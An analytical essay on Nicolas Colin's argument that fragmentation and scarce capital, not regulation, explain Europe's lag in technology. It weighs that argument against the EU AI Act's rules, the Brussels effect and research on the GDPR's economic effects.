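# Nicolas Colin, the EU AI Act and Europe's weak position in AI

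## Who Nicolas Colin is, and what the AI Act and the Brussels effect are

Nicolas Colin is a French essayist, startup investor and former government official who writes about economic development, particularly why Europe builds so little of the digital technology it uses. The AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's best-known response to artificial intelligence, and lawmakers hoped it would make Europe a global leader in trustworthy AI. European rules have sometimes spread well beyond Europe, a process that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Colin considers the industrial side of this strategy, asking what Europe would have to do to catch up with the countries whose companies it regulates.

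### Colin's career and interests

Colin grew up in France and studied engineering in the 1990s. He told the Hidden Forces podcast in December 2025 that he graduated just after the dotcom crash, when engineering had lost its appeal, and never practised it. He turned to political science and public administration and joined the French civil service. *Nicolas Colin*, a platform.coop biography from his years as an investor, lists a computer science degree from Telecom Bretagne, followed by Sciences Po, the École nationale d'administration (which trained much of France's administrative elite) and a post as an inspector of finances. Colin calls this period his time at the Treasury.

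He knows digital rules from the regulator's side as well as the investor's. He and Pierre Collin, a member of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), led a report for the French government on taxing the digital economy. According to OuiShare Fest's *Nicolas Colin* (2015), he also sat on the board of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, as a nominee of the Speaker of the National Assembly.

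Colin left government to found a startup, which he says "failed miserably". In 2013 he co-founded The Family with Alice Zagury and Oussama Ammar, an accelerator that backed very young companies and helped them grow. It opened offices in London, Paris and Berlin, built a portfolio of about a hundred companies, and stopped investing in 2021. In December 2025 Colin was still managing that portfolio and advising investment firms on research. *Nicolas Colin*, an undated biography from the venture capital firm Vsquared, lists him as the firm's head of research.

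At The Family, Colin handled policy. He compared the job to being foreign minister for the startup world, because he spoke to officials, large companies and journalists. He argued that Europe should help startups instead of resisting them, but not that governments should stand back. His main influence was the economist Carlota Perez, who divides the period since the Industrial Revolution into five technological revolutions. In Colin's reading, mass production brought inequality and conflict until Western governments built social insurance after the Second World War, and the digital economy needs its own new institutions before its gains reach everyone. His book *Hedge: A Greater Safety Net for the Entrepreneurial Age* is also about social protection, and it prompted Parlons Futur's 2019 interview, *Exclusive Q&A with Nicolas Colin*.

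These roles give Colin a stake in the success of European startups. He told Hidden Forces that he has "vested interests in Europe catching up", and when the host asked whether he cared more about society or the value of his portfolio, he replied that the two were correlated. His stake is relevant to his argument that Europe ought to steer more capital into companies, since he invests in companies for a living. He also holds views that one might not expect from an investor. He rejects the view that over-regulation explains Europe's weakness, and according to *Late-Cycle Investment Theory*, the Hidden Forces web page for the same interview, he had declared by 2023 that "the door is closing on startups".

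### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that only executes rules set by its programmers falls outside the definition. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a company that develops a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it.

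The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, regardless of nationality. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. It exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market.

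Lawmakers wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but they also had a commercial reason to prevent differences between national AI rules. Some member states were already considering their own, and the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states in its introductory recitals that diverging rules could fragment the internal market. Colin also blames fragmentation for Europe's difficulties, but he mainly means the language and cultural barriers between European countries, which a common AI law does not remove.

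The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and the European Commission describes four levels. The same technique can fall under different levels depending on how someone uses it.

The AI Act bans nine practices, by the Commission's count. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Another is emotion recognition at work or in schools, although an airline may still monitor a pilot's tiredness for safety reasons. The Act also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but a member state can pass a law allowing it for narrow purposes, such as searching for a missing person. Police then normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

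Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Legislators added a ninth in 2026, which takes effect that December and concerns child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from marketing a system intended to generate such material, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces it because the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

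**High-risk systems** carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Some are products that EU safety law already covers, such as AI-based medical software, or safety components of such products. Others are used for purposes that the Act lists in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration.

Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is a typical case. Before selling it, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, log the system's activity, write detailed technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider must also formally check the software against these requirements (a "conformity assessment") and register it in an EU database. Once the software is on sale, the provider has to monitor it and report serious incidents.

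The employer that uses the software must also follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them. An applicant can ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal effects. None of this applies yet, because legislators have postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

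The AI Act imposes **transparency duties** on some systems whose main danger is that people do not know what they are dealing with. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most of these duties have applied since August 2026.

**Minimal risk.** The great majority of AI systems in use in the EU, spam filters among them, carry no new duties at all.

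The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on them. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model needs to know how it works, so the provider must document the model and share information with the company. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

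Further duties apply to the most advanced models, which could, for example, help someone carry out a biological or large-scale cyber attack, or could escape human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetical steps. A provider can contest this by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them, including by fines, since August 2026. National authorities supervise most of the rest of the Act.

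The fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for most other breaches. Under the Act's penalty rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, member states must also consider the interests and economic viability of small companies, including startups.

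### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Bradford coined the term in a 2012 paper and used it as the title of a 2020 book. According to the newsletter Silicon Continent, the effect arises because companies want to sell in the large EU market, and many find it easier to follow EU rules everywhere than to follow different rules in different places. Governments outside Europe can also copy the rules into their own law. The usual example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and carries fines of up to 4% of a company's global turnover. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, sharply criticises EU technology rules but accepts that the GDPR set new global standards. The Brussels effect is different from the AI Act's legal reach over foreign companies.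 An American developer that documents its model to sell it in France is obeying the law. The Brussels effect begins when the developer gives customers in Texas the same documentation because one procedure is cheaper than two.

### Colin's publications and the law's timetable

Colin started his newsletter in early 2017 under the name *European Straits*. It is now called *Drift Signal*, and he has published more than 250 editions. He also co-writes *Currency of Power*, a newsletter about the international monetary system. He has written for the Financial Times, Foreign Affairs, Politico Europe and Sifted, a publication on European startups.

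Colin told Hidden Forces that he wrote a great deal during the pandemic, stopped for a few years between 2021 and 2023 while he restructured his firm and looked after its portfolio, and mostly resumed only in 2025. The break was not complete, as his 2023 verdict on startups shows, but it coincided with much of the AI Act's development. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, according to *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025).

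| Period | The AI Act | Colin's writing |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal and negotiations begin | Regular newsletter editions and columns in Sifted |
| Late 2021 to 2023 | Parliament and the member states negotiate the text | Largely stops |
| 2024 | Parliament votes in March; the Act enters into force on 1 August | Not yet back to regular writing |
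| February 2025 | The first bans apply from 2 February | Essay on Europe's technological lag, 10 February |
| Summer 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August | Paper on late-cycle investment theory, his thesis that AI continues an existing technological revolution |
| November and December 2025 | The Commission proposes to simplify the Act and delay parts of it | Hidden Forces interview |

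Colin was still publishing when the proposal appeared. *Explore every episode of the podcast Drift Signal*, a third-party list of the newsletter's audio editions, runs to 29 September 2021, and its last entries deal with French startup funding, cycling in cities and the future of trade unions. When he came back from his break, he named the launch of ChatGPT, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the re-election of Donald Trump as the events he felt he had to catch up with. He did not include the AI Act. The break can explain why he took no visible part in the debate over the draft, but not why he has paid the law so little attention since 2025, when its first duties took effect.

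Searches for his work in *Drift Signal*, *European Straits* and Sifted found essays and interviews on startups, capital and Europe's place in the world economy, but none devoted to the AI Act or the Brussels effect. He may have written about either subject in the paywalled part of the newsletter, the Financial Times or the French press. He comes closest in his essay of 10 February 2025, *Le décrochage technologique européen, fatalité ou sursaut ?*, published as governments gathered in Paris for an AI summit. In it he lists the usual explanations for Europe's failure to produce technology giants, including excessive regulation, which he calls a mistaken diagnosis in a brief parenthesis.

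## Why Colin does not blame regulation for Europe's weakness in technology

Colin dismisses over-regulation in a parenthesis, without argument. His reasons are in his preferred explanation, which takes up the first two parts of the February 2025 essay. He begins with the 2010s, when he thinks Europe seriously tried to compete with the United States and China in the digital economy but had little success apart from Spotify. Some companies retreated to their home markets. Others collapsed, such as the battery maker Northvolt and the payments company Wirecard, and many became "national champions" that remain obscure abroad. Colin does not regard them all as failures, since many earned good returns for their investors, but he wants to know why they got no further.

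Colin lists four common explanations: excessive regulation, a shortage of persistent founders, weak links between research and business, and a lack of capital. The argument about founders comes from the investor Ian Hogarth, who also plays down regulation. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, Hogarth (2024) agrees that European founders face more bureaucracy than Americans, but says the most determined founders he knows in Germany push through it. He puts more weight on experienced founders who start another company.

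### Small markets and scarce capital

Colin blames Europe's weakness in technology on fragmentation. American companies also face rules that vary from state to state, and he thinks they cope easily. But a European company that expands across a border faces a new language and culture, which he considers much harder barriers. He points out that even Sifted, which covers startups across the continent, publishes reports country by country. He also thinks Brexit ended any hope of a single European digital ecosystem.

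In the second part of the essay, Colin argues that a few wealthy families dominate capitalism in most of the world through closed networks, so fewer investors compete to decide where capital goes. He bases this on Joe Studwell's book *Asian Godfathers* and on his own experience in France and Germany. He makes an exception for the United States and, to some extent, for Britain and China. American financial markets are so deep and varied that money is still left for risky investments after conventional ones have taken all they can absorb.

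Venture capital depends on that surplus. Venture funds invest in young companies, expect many to fail, and need a few to grow very large. A company that sells in only one European country rarely looks able to grow that much. Colin concludes that concentrated wealth and fragmentation together make it almost impossible for European companies to reach the size venture investors look for. He lists lack of capital among the usual explanations, but in his own account it is partly a result of small markets. He later said in *Drift Signal* that European founders can either stay local and risk irrelevance, or go global and risk losing what made them unique.

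According to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a research summary from NBER, an American economics institute, annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. American funds have raised about $800 billion more than EU funds since 2013. These figures show that Europe is short of capital, but not that family wealth is the reason. *Scaling needs scale*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, supports Colin on the fragmented single market but attributes the lack of capital to fragmented capital markets and large institutional investors that avoid risk.

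Part of Colin's argument is in tension with his dismissal of regulation. He follows the geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan in tracing American prosperity to geography, natural resources and immigration. Colin writes that these advantages make the country so secure that the federal government can intervene relatively little and give entrepreneurs unusual freedom. If that freedom helps American founders, heavier government intervention presumably hinders European founders to some extent. The two positions are compatible if regulation is a minor cause of Europe's weakness, but Colin does not explain how he reconciles them.

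### Too many rules, or different rules

Colin had rejected the regulatory explanation years earlier. In his newsletter of 28 October 2020, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de Drift Signal*, he wrote that the main difference between Europe and America was "not about more or less regulation" but about outlook. In his view, Europeans treat their continent as a base they can leave and return to, while Americans feel that they have already arrived.

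In the same edition he called it a misconception that the United States has fewer regulations. He wrote that Americans face a maze of rules that differ across the 50 states and consider it normal to pay a lawyer to guide them through it. The country had roughly 300,000 lawyers in 1970 and more than 1.2 million by 2010, an increase he thought unlikely in a place free of regulation. The number of lawyers is a poor measure of regulation, because lawyers also handle lawsuits, contracts and divorces. His comparison does show that a large technology industry can grow in a country whose rules vary by state.

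In December 2025 Colin told Hidden Forces that European markets are small, that building a business across borders is difficult, and that there are many lines of fragmentation, "like regulations, language, culture". Including regulation here need not contradict the essay he had published ten months earlier. A company can suffer because there are too many rules, or because the rules differ between countries. A strict law that applied identically in all 27 member states would add to the burden but remove the differences. Colin has not drawn this distinction himself, but he rejects the complaint about excessive rules and accepts, at least in passing, the complaint about differing ones.

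The best-known figures on European technology law mix two complaints, one about the amount of regulation and the other about its division among national systems. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU had around 100 laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, a passage Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*. The number of laws does not measure how demanding each law is. The number of regulators is about ten per member state, so it largely reflects the division of Europe into national systems. Draghi criticised both, arguing that costly procedures in separate national systems discourage inventors from registering their intellectual property, and that many EU laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harm that may never occur. Lawfare, an American legal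 publication, adds that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies call regulatory obstacles and administrative burdens their greatest challenge.

The GDPR was supposed to give Europe one set of privacy rules, but Silicon Continent notes that it lets member states make their own in 15 areas. Colin's critics can therefore argue that legislators created some of Europe's fragmentation and could remove it far more easily than a language barrier.

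### Garicano's case against the AI Act

Stanley Pignal of the Economist holds the opposing view. In a column that Pixel Envy's *‘How Europe Regulated Itself Into American Vassalage’* quotes, he writes that decades of over-regulation left European businesses unable to compete with American ones, even at home. Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, applies this view to AI in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* (2025). He believes the Act and the GDPR together will make Europe miss the AI transformation.

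Colin's main example is an American entrepreneur he met in Palo Alto, who was building an AI tutor that works out what each child has not understood and adapts the lessons. The entrepreneur would not enter the European market because the product would soon be illegal there. This overstates the Act, which classes software that evaluates learning outcomes and directs learning as high-risk. The provider could sell the tutor after meeting the same duties as a maker of CV-screening software. The ban on emotion recognition in schools would rule out only one possible feature, responding to pupils' frustration.

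Garicano also attributes part of the difficulty to the GDPR. Under that law, a company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, which makes it hard to justify recording everything a pupil does. People also have a right not to be subjected to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and according to the law's introductory text, such decisions should not concern children. The entrepreneur would still face these limits if the AI Act were repealed. This single case shows that the Act's reputation can deter a company before its duties apply, but not how many companies stay away.

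Garicano's wider complaint is about enforcement. At least 27 national authorities will supervise the market, and each needs staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Silicon Continent reports that the EU institutions already struggle to find such people. If the authorities read the same text differently, a law meant to unify the market will divide it again. This objection fits with Colin's emphasis on fragmentation, and Garicano names "the fragmentation that prevents scale" among the problems Europe has to solve.

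He is less persuasive on the number of AI models. American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, and he thinks the Act will widen this gap. The Act can hardly have caused the gap, because its rules for such models took effect only in August 2025.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so economists have had time to measure its effects. They usually compare changes in Europe with changes elsewhere over the same period and attribute the difference to the law.

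In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered the store fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have had some value. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

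The study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, which is a serious weakness. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that such apps are hard to find, since the GDPR covers any company that processes the data of EU residents. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point to another cause. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and the Play Store lost more than 116,000 in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar collapse. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd if a European law had removed a third of the world's apps. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. The developer survey supports that smaller claim, but Google's clean-up probably explains a large part of the headline figures.

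The evidence on investment is stronger. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. Its data ran from more than two years before the GDPR's adoption to almost a year after it took effect, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, as Silicon Continent reports, and by about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data. Venture investment in the EU still grew until 2021, but more slowly than the comparison would predict.

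A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially with newer companies and those that work with data. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, puts the reduction at 13%, based on nearly 100,000 deals. Colin's argument about capital helps explain why this matters. European startups rely on American investors to make up for the lack of money at home, so a rule that discourages those investors does more harm than it would in a continent with deep capital markets.

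Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed this literature in *Innovation and the GDPR* in February 2026. They had expected a modest effect but concluded that the GDPR significantly harms innovation in Europe. They share the doubts about the app study. They also reject a popular estimate, which Draghi has cited, that the law raised European companies' data costs by 20%. That estimate assumes the GDPR makes storing data more expensive than computing with it, although the law covers both.

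The harm that researchers have measured is mostly small. German firms did not innovate less overall up to 2020, but they shifted from products new to the market towards products new only to themselves. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%. Firms report more harm in opinion surveys, particularly for AI. In 2024, 52% of the companies surveyed by the German industry association Bitkom said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year earlier. When a research institute asked firms in Germany's information economy a similar question, the share was 24%.

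The review's finding on GDPR compliance software supports Colin more directly than anything in his own essay. The GDPR created demand for this software, and several startups selling it grew to be worth over a billion dollars. American firms came to dominate the market, even though European law had created it. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to demand in North America and to weak venture capital and fragmented markets in Europe.

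### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford agrees with Colin that regulation is not the main cause of Europe's weakness in technology. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap with the United States is large: European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. But she argues that critics mistake a coincidence for a cause when they blame Europe's strict technology laws for its small number of technology giants. She gives more weight to other differences from the United States, namely Europe's fragmented digital market, underdeveloped capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that deter risk-taking, and lack of an immigration policy that would attract foreign talent.

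The timing supports her. Amazon and Google were founded in the 1990s, before the GDPR and the AI Act, so neither law can explain why those companies did not start in Europe, although Europe did have an older data protection law from 1995. Her list overlaps with Colin's on markets and capital, but her remedies are mostly legal reforms, which cannot give Europe a common language.

Bradford goes too far when she says that the choice to regulate is not the problem. The investment studies and the 2026 review give good reason to think that the GDPR has a cost. But they do not show that this cost is the main reason for Europe's weakness, which is all Colin's claim requires. Tristan Marcelin, a researcher at the European Parliament, takes a similar middle position in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (2025), where he warns that simpler digital laws may not be enough to boost innovation.

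None of the studies of apps, investment or innovation concerns the AI Act, and Draghi's figures are for EU technology law as a whole. Only Garicano's example and his points about national authorities are directly about the Act. The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the Act's effects, because it covers almost every company that handles personal data, while the Act adds no duties for most AI systems. The GDPR may still indicate when any harm would appear. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that its effects were much weaker between its adoption and its application than afterwards. If investors respond to the AI Act in the same way, most of the effect of its high-risk rules will come only after December 2027.

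### What repeal would change for one company

Imagine a French company with 40 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland. Its product is high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose the high-risk duties already apply and the EU then repeals the whole Act.

| Cost to the company | After repeal |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment, technical documentation, conformity assessment and registration | Ends, although some customers may still ask for tests |
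| Answering national AI authorities | Ends |
| GDPR duties for applicants' data and automated decisions | Remains |
| Checking the product against five countries' employment laws | Remains |
| Translating the product and testing it on CVs in five languages | Remains |
| Learning five systems of qualifications and hiring customs | Remains |
| Sales and support staff who know each market | Remains |
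| Finding investors who will pay for the expansion | Remains |

The company does most of its AI Act work once, because the same documentation serves all five countries. But it has to pay for language, sales and employment law again in each new market, and these are the costs that Colin emphasises.

The result supports Colin less if the company has ten employees and sells only in France. It has almost no language costs, and the documentation takes up a much larger share of its budget. A large American competitor can spread the cost of the same work over far more customers, so the Act may be hardest on small European companies that have not yet expanded.

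Repeal could also raise the company's compliance costs, because member states might return to their own AI laws. If all five countries passed one, the company would have to comply with five sets of AI rules instead of one.

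## Colin's alternative: Europe as a developing economy that masters existing technology

Repealing rules will not cure Europe's weakness if over-regulation did not cause it. Colin wants Europe to master and improve technologies that others have already invented, instead of competing head-on with the United States in emerging ones. He made this case in 2019 in *Europe Is a Developing Economy* and updated it in his essay of February 2025.

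Colin calls Europe "developing" because it has to catch up in the new economy of computing and networks, not because it is poor. France and Germany did well in the age of mass production, and Europe still lives on the wealth it built up then, but he writes that the change to the new economy "has reset all the clocks".

Colin got the idea from China. He began following its technology companies after Alibaba's stock-market listing in 2014, and later toured several Chinese cities. European founders and investors had spent years copying Silicon Valley, mostly without success. Silicon Valley had taken eight decades to grow, while China built its industry much faster and with active help from the Communist Party. Colin reasoned that if two such different routes existed, there might also be a European one.

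### The Asian model and its European translation

Colin takes his model from Studwell's *How Asia Works*, which compares eight East Asian economies. Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and mainland China succeeded, while Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines fell into the "middle-income trap", meaning they escaped poverty but never caught up with rich countries.

The successful governments began with land reform. Most people were farmers, and landlords took much of what they produced. Redistributing the land gave farmers a reason to grow more, and people without training could add to the country's output where they already lived. Colin's European equivalent of farming is what he calls proximity services, such as childcare, elderly care, shops and restaurants. These jobs are not very productive, but they employ the most people, and workers have to live near their customers. High property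 costs in cities keep workers away and make it impossible for many of these businesses to survive. Colin therefore wants "Georgist" reform, named after the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, which would treat urban land as a common good. He points to Singapore as a model and to Hong Kong, Paris and London as warnings.

Studwell calls the next step "export discipline". The state supports a company only if it grows and competes successfully in foreign markets, so a business cannot rely on subsidies while serving captive customers at home. Colin would apply this to software businesses and industries that save energy. Such companies become more productive as they grow, and he expected them to draw workers from proximity services and train them on the job.

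The last step is financial repression, in which the state limits where people can put their money so that more of it stays in the domestic economy. Colin would steer European capital towards exporters and towards the transport and housing that proximity services need. He accepts that investors would miss out on higher returns abroad and that Europe would have to give up some foreign investment. He blames large foreign corporations for ending Malaysia's development, because they used its cheap labour and contributed little else.

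This is the weakest part of applying South Korea's example to Europe. European startups would suffer if Europe shut out American venture funds before it had a replacement. EU treaties also protect the free movement of capital, both between member states and, with exceptions, to and from other countries. The EU would need its members to agree to change those rules, whereas South Korea's government could change its own.

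Colin doubted that European leaders could carry out the plan. He acknowledged a common objection to Studwell, that authoritarian governments such as Park Chung-hee's in South Korea had carried out these policies. He said he was not sure he would want to see Europe try them undemocratically.

### The 2025 version

In February 2025 Colin compared Europe with South Korea in the 1970s, which learned to make cars well without having invented them. He wants Europe to deploy renewable energy on a large scale, modernise its infrastructure, excel at advanced digital services and invest in some kinds of manufacturing, including semiconductors. He also wants capital to move out of property and into productive companies, again through financial repression.

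Colin changed his equivalent of land reform to self-employment and entrepreneurship after visits to Algeria and Nigeria in 2024. He still wanted workers to move eventually from small-scale self-employment to better jobs in technology and industry, much as Asian farmers had moved into factories.

In Colin's plan, AI is a tool for industry. He expects the next successful AI companies to be specialised suppliers within larger industrial supply chains, like the Japanese parts makers that Toyota came to depend on, rather than technology giants. A company might, for example, build software that detects faulty welds and adapt it closely to a few carmakers' production lines. Colin does not make the connection, but such companies also suit a fragmented continent, because they sell to a small number of engineering departments instead of millions of consumers who speak different languages.

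Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the next phase of AI will depend on scientific talent and industrial know-how, and notes that the EU receives 22% of citations to AI research, against 17% for the United States. Baqué, in *Why Europe's hidden AI advantage lies in the application layer*, also sees an opening for Europe in applications built on industrial expertise, though he founded the AI company Neural Concept and so has a commercial interest in this view. Citations measure research, and according to Colin, Europe has struggled to turn such strengths into large companies.

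Exports are a harder problem, because export discipline only works if foreign markets are open enough for companies to prove themselves there. In the same essay, Colin predicted that Donald Trump would use tariffs to restrict access to the American market while American companies expanded abroad. He said Europe should raise the productivity of its capital, promote exports and stop too much money from leaving for American markets, rather than retaliate with protectionism of its own. He does not explain which countries would buy what Europe can no longer sell to the United States.

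### Late-cycle investment theory

Colin's advice that Europe follow instead of invent depends on his view of how mature computing is. If it is mature, Europe can study methods that already work, but if AI has started a new revolution, Europe might spend years mastering the wrong things.

He takes his framework from Perez. In the Hidden Forces interview he lists her five revolutions: the Industrial Revolution; steam and railways; electricity, steel and heavy engineering; oil, automobiles and mass production; and computing and networks, which began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each goes through four phases. Money pours into a new technology during *irruption*, and speculation takes over during *frenzy*, which usually ends in a crash. The technology spreads through the economy during *synergy*, when the dominant companies emerge. Those companies enjoy their position during *maturity*,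 while growth slows and investors look for something new.

Perez published the theory in 2002, in the slump after the dotcom bubble. As Stratechery recounts, she argued that the internet was in the middle of a natural transition to a golden age, which was a good call when many investors had given up on it. Colin thinks that golden age has now ended. His main evidence is that everyone can identify the winners. When he wrote in February 2025, the seven largest American technology companies, the "Magnificent Seven", made up nearly 30% of the value of the S&P 500. He also reads inflation as a sign of maturity, because he thinks new money raises prices once a technology no longer brings large productivity gains. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine are simpler explanations for the inflation of those years.

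The 1970s are his model for the present.

| | 1970s | Colin's present-day equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Mature technology | Mass production | Computing and networks |
| Dominant shares | The "Nifty Fifty", large companies that investors considered safe | The Magnificent Seven |
| New source of efficiency | Lean production, led by Toyota | AI |
| Financial shock | The United States ends the dollar's link to gold | Trump's tariffs, promotion of digital dollars and pressure on the Federal Reserve |
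| Countries catching up | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | China, India and the Gulf states |
| Beginning of the next revolution | The microprocessor | Possibly an electricity grid controlled by software |

Colin has a hunch that a software-controlled electricity grid could become a platform for new industries. It came to him after an analyst told him in May 2025 that China had overtaken France in the share of its energy that it uses as electricity. Before that happens, he expects two or three decades of growth driven mainly by trade and finance. He considers electrifying the economy "the hard stuff of the day" and thinks China is ahead. He says France has never led a technological revolution but is good at following. He would consider inviting Chinese companies into joint ventures so that Europeans could learn from them, as China once learned from Western companies.

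Colin gives three reasons for treating AI as a continuation of computing. People adopted it very quickly, so he infers that they understood it at once, and "if everyone understands it in an instant, it's not radical." Large technology companies launched models similar to ChatGPT within months. And success in AI seemed to depend on money and access to chips, which established companies already had, "at least until" the breakthrough by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

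These reasons depend on an idea of "radical" that Colin takes from the investor Jerry Neumann, who thinks startups succeed when a technology is so uncertain that established companies stay away, giving newcomers time to build a strong position. By this standard AI was not radical, because the incumbents rushed in. But the standard measures how companies compete for a technology, and AI could still transform the economy. Quick adoption is also weak evidence that AI isn't radical. ChatGPT spread fast because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned, whereas the first motorists needed roads and petrol stations. The incumbents did not win outright either. OpenAI and Anthropic, founded in 2015 and 2021, now compete with Google for the strongest models, although they have needed enormous amounts of capital and chips.

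Readers of Perez disagree about AI. Andrew Curry, in Just Two Things' *10 July 2025. AI* (2025), had independently wondered whether AI was the end of the digital wave, because he could not see a business model that would justify US investment in it. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, thinks AI is the core of a new revolution that Perez did not foresee. American Affairs' *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?* treats the microprocessor era as nearly over, as Colin does, but leaves open what might replace it.

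AI results from 2026 make Colin's comparison with lean production harder to defend. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to certain hard questions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Lean production made factories more efficient, but it did not make discoveries in other fields. A technology that makes such discoveries could lower the cost of invention across the economy, which looks more like the start of a technological revolution than the end of one.

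Perez's theory is about economies, however, and a proof is not an industry. AI still runs on computing power and networks, so Colin may be right about its origins but wrong about its consequences. By his own theory, that mistake would be serious for Europe. He told Hidden Forces that every technological revolution is "a reshuffling of the cards", in which a leader can lose its place to a country that builds the new technology faster. If AI is such a revolution, companies are taking those places now, and Europe should be less content to follow.

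### The place of rules and institutions

Colin's theory gives governments a large role. He used his case for new institutions to persuade European officials that technology "should be supported as opposed to curbed". In the 2025 interview, he described what a successor to the postwar welfare state would have to do.

Colin expects robots and AI to automate factory work entirely, with China leading because it needs to replace a shrinking workforce. Europe could then keep its factories, since cheap foreign labour would no longer be a reason to move them, but they would employ almost nobody. Most people would work in proximity services, where being human makes a difference. In the twentieth century, workers accepted monotonous factory jobs in return for security and steady wages. Colin thinks the next bargain will be about housing in large cities and a safety net for people with incomes as irregular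 as those of the self-employed today.

This prediction undermines part of his development plan. In 2019 he expected export industries to absorb workers from proximity services, and in February 2025 he still wanted workers to move into industrial and technology jobs. If factories employ almost nobody, there will be fewer of these jobs. Exports could still make Europe richer, but most workers would gain only if governments found another way to share the income. Housing and social insurance therefore become much more important to the plan than they were in South Korea.

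Colin wrote in 2019 that some Europeans were tempted to give up on building large technology companies and concentrate on regulation. He called this a dead end: "Regulation alone doesn't make a region competitive." He favoured a "techno-utilitarian approach", a term he borrowed from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, in which governments use rules to help technology companies grow. He thought sound rules could make local companies more competitive by forcing them to improve, and that strong local companies could push back against foolish or protectionist rules. He did not want more rules meant to slow down outsiders.

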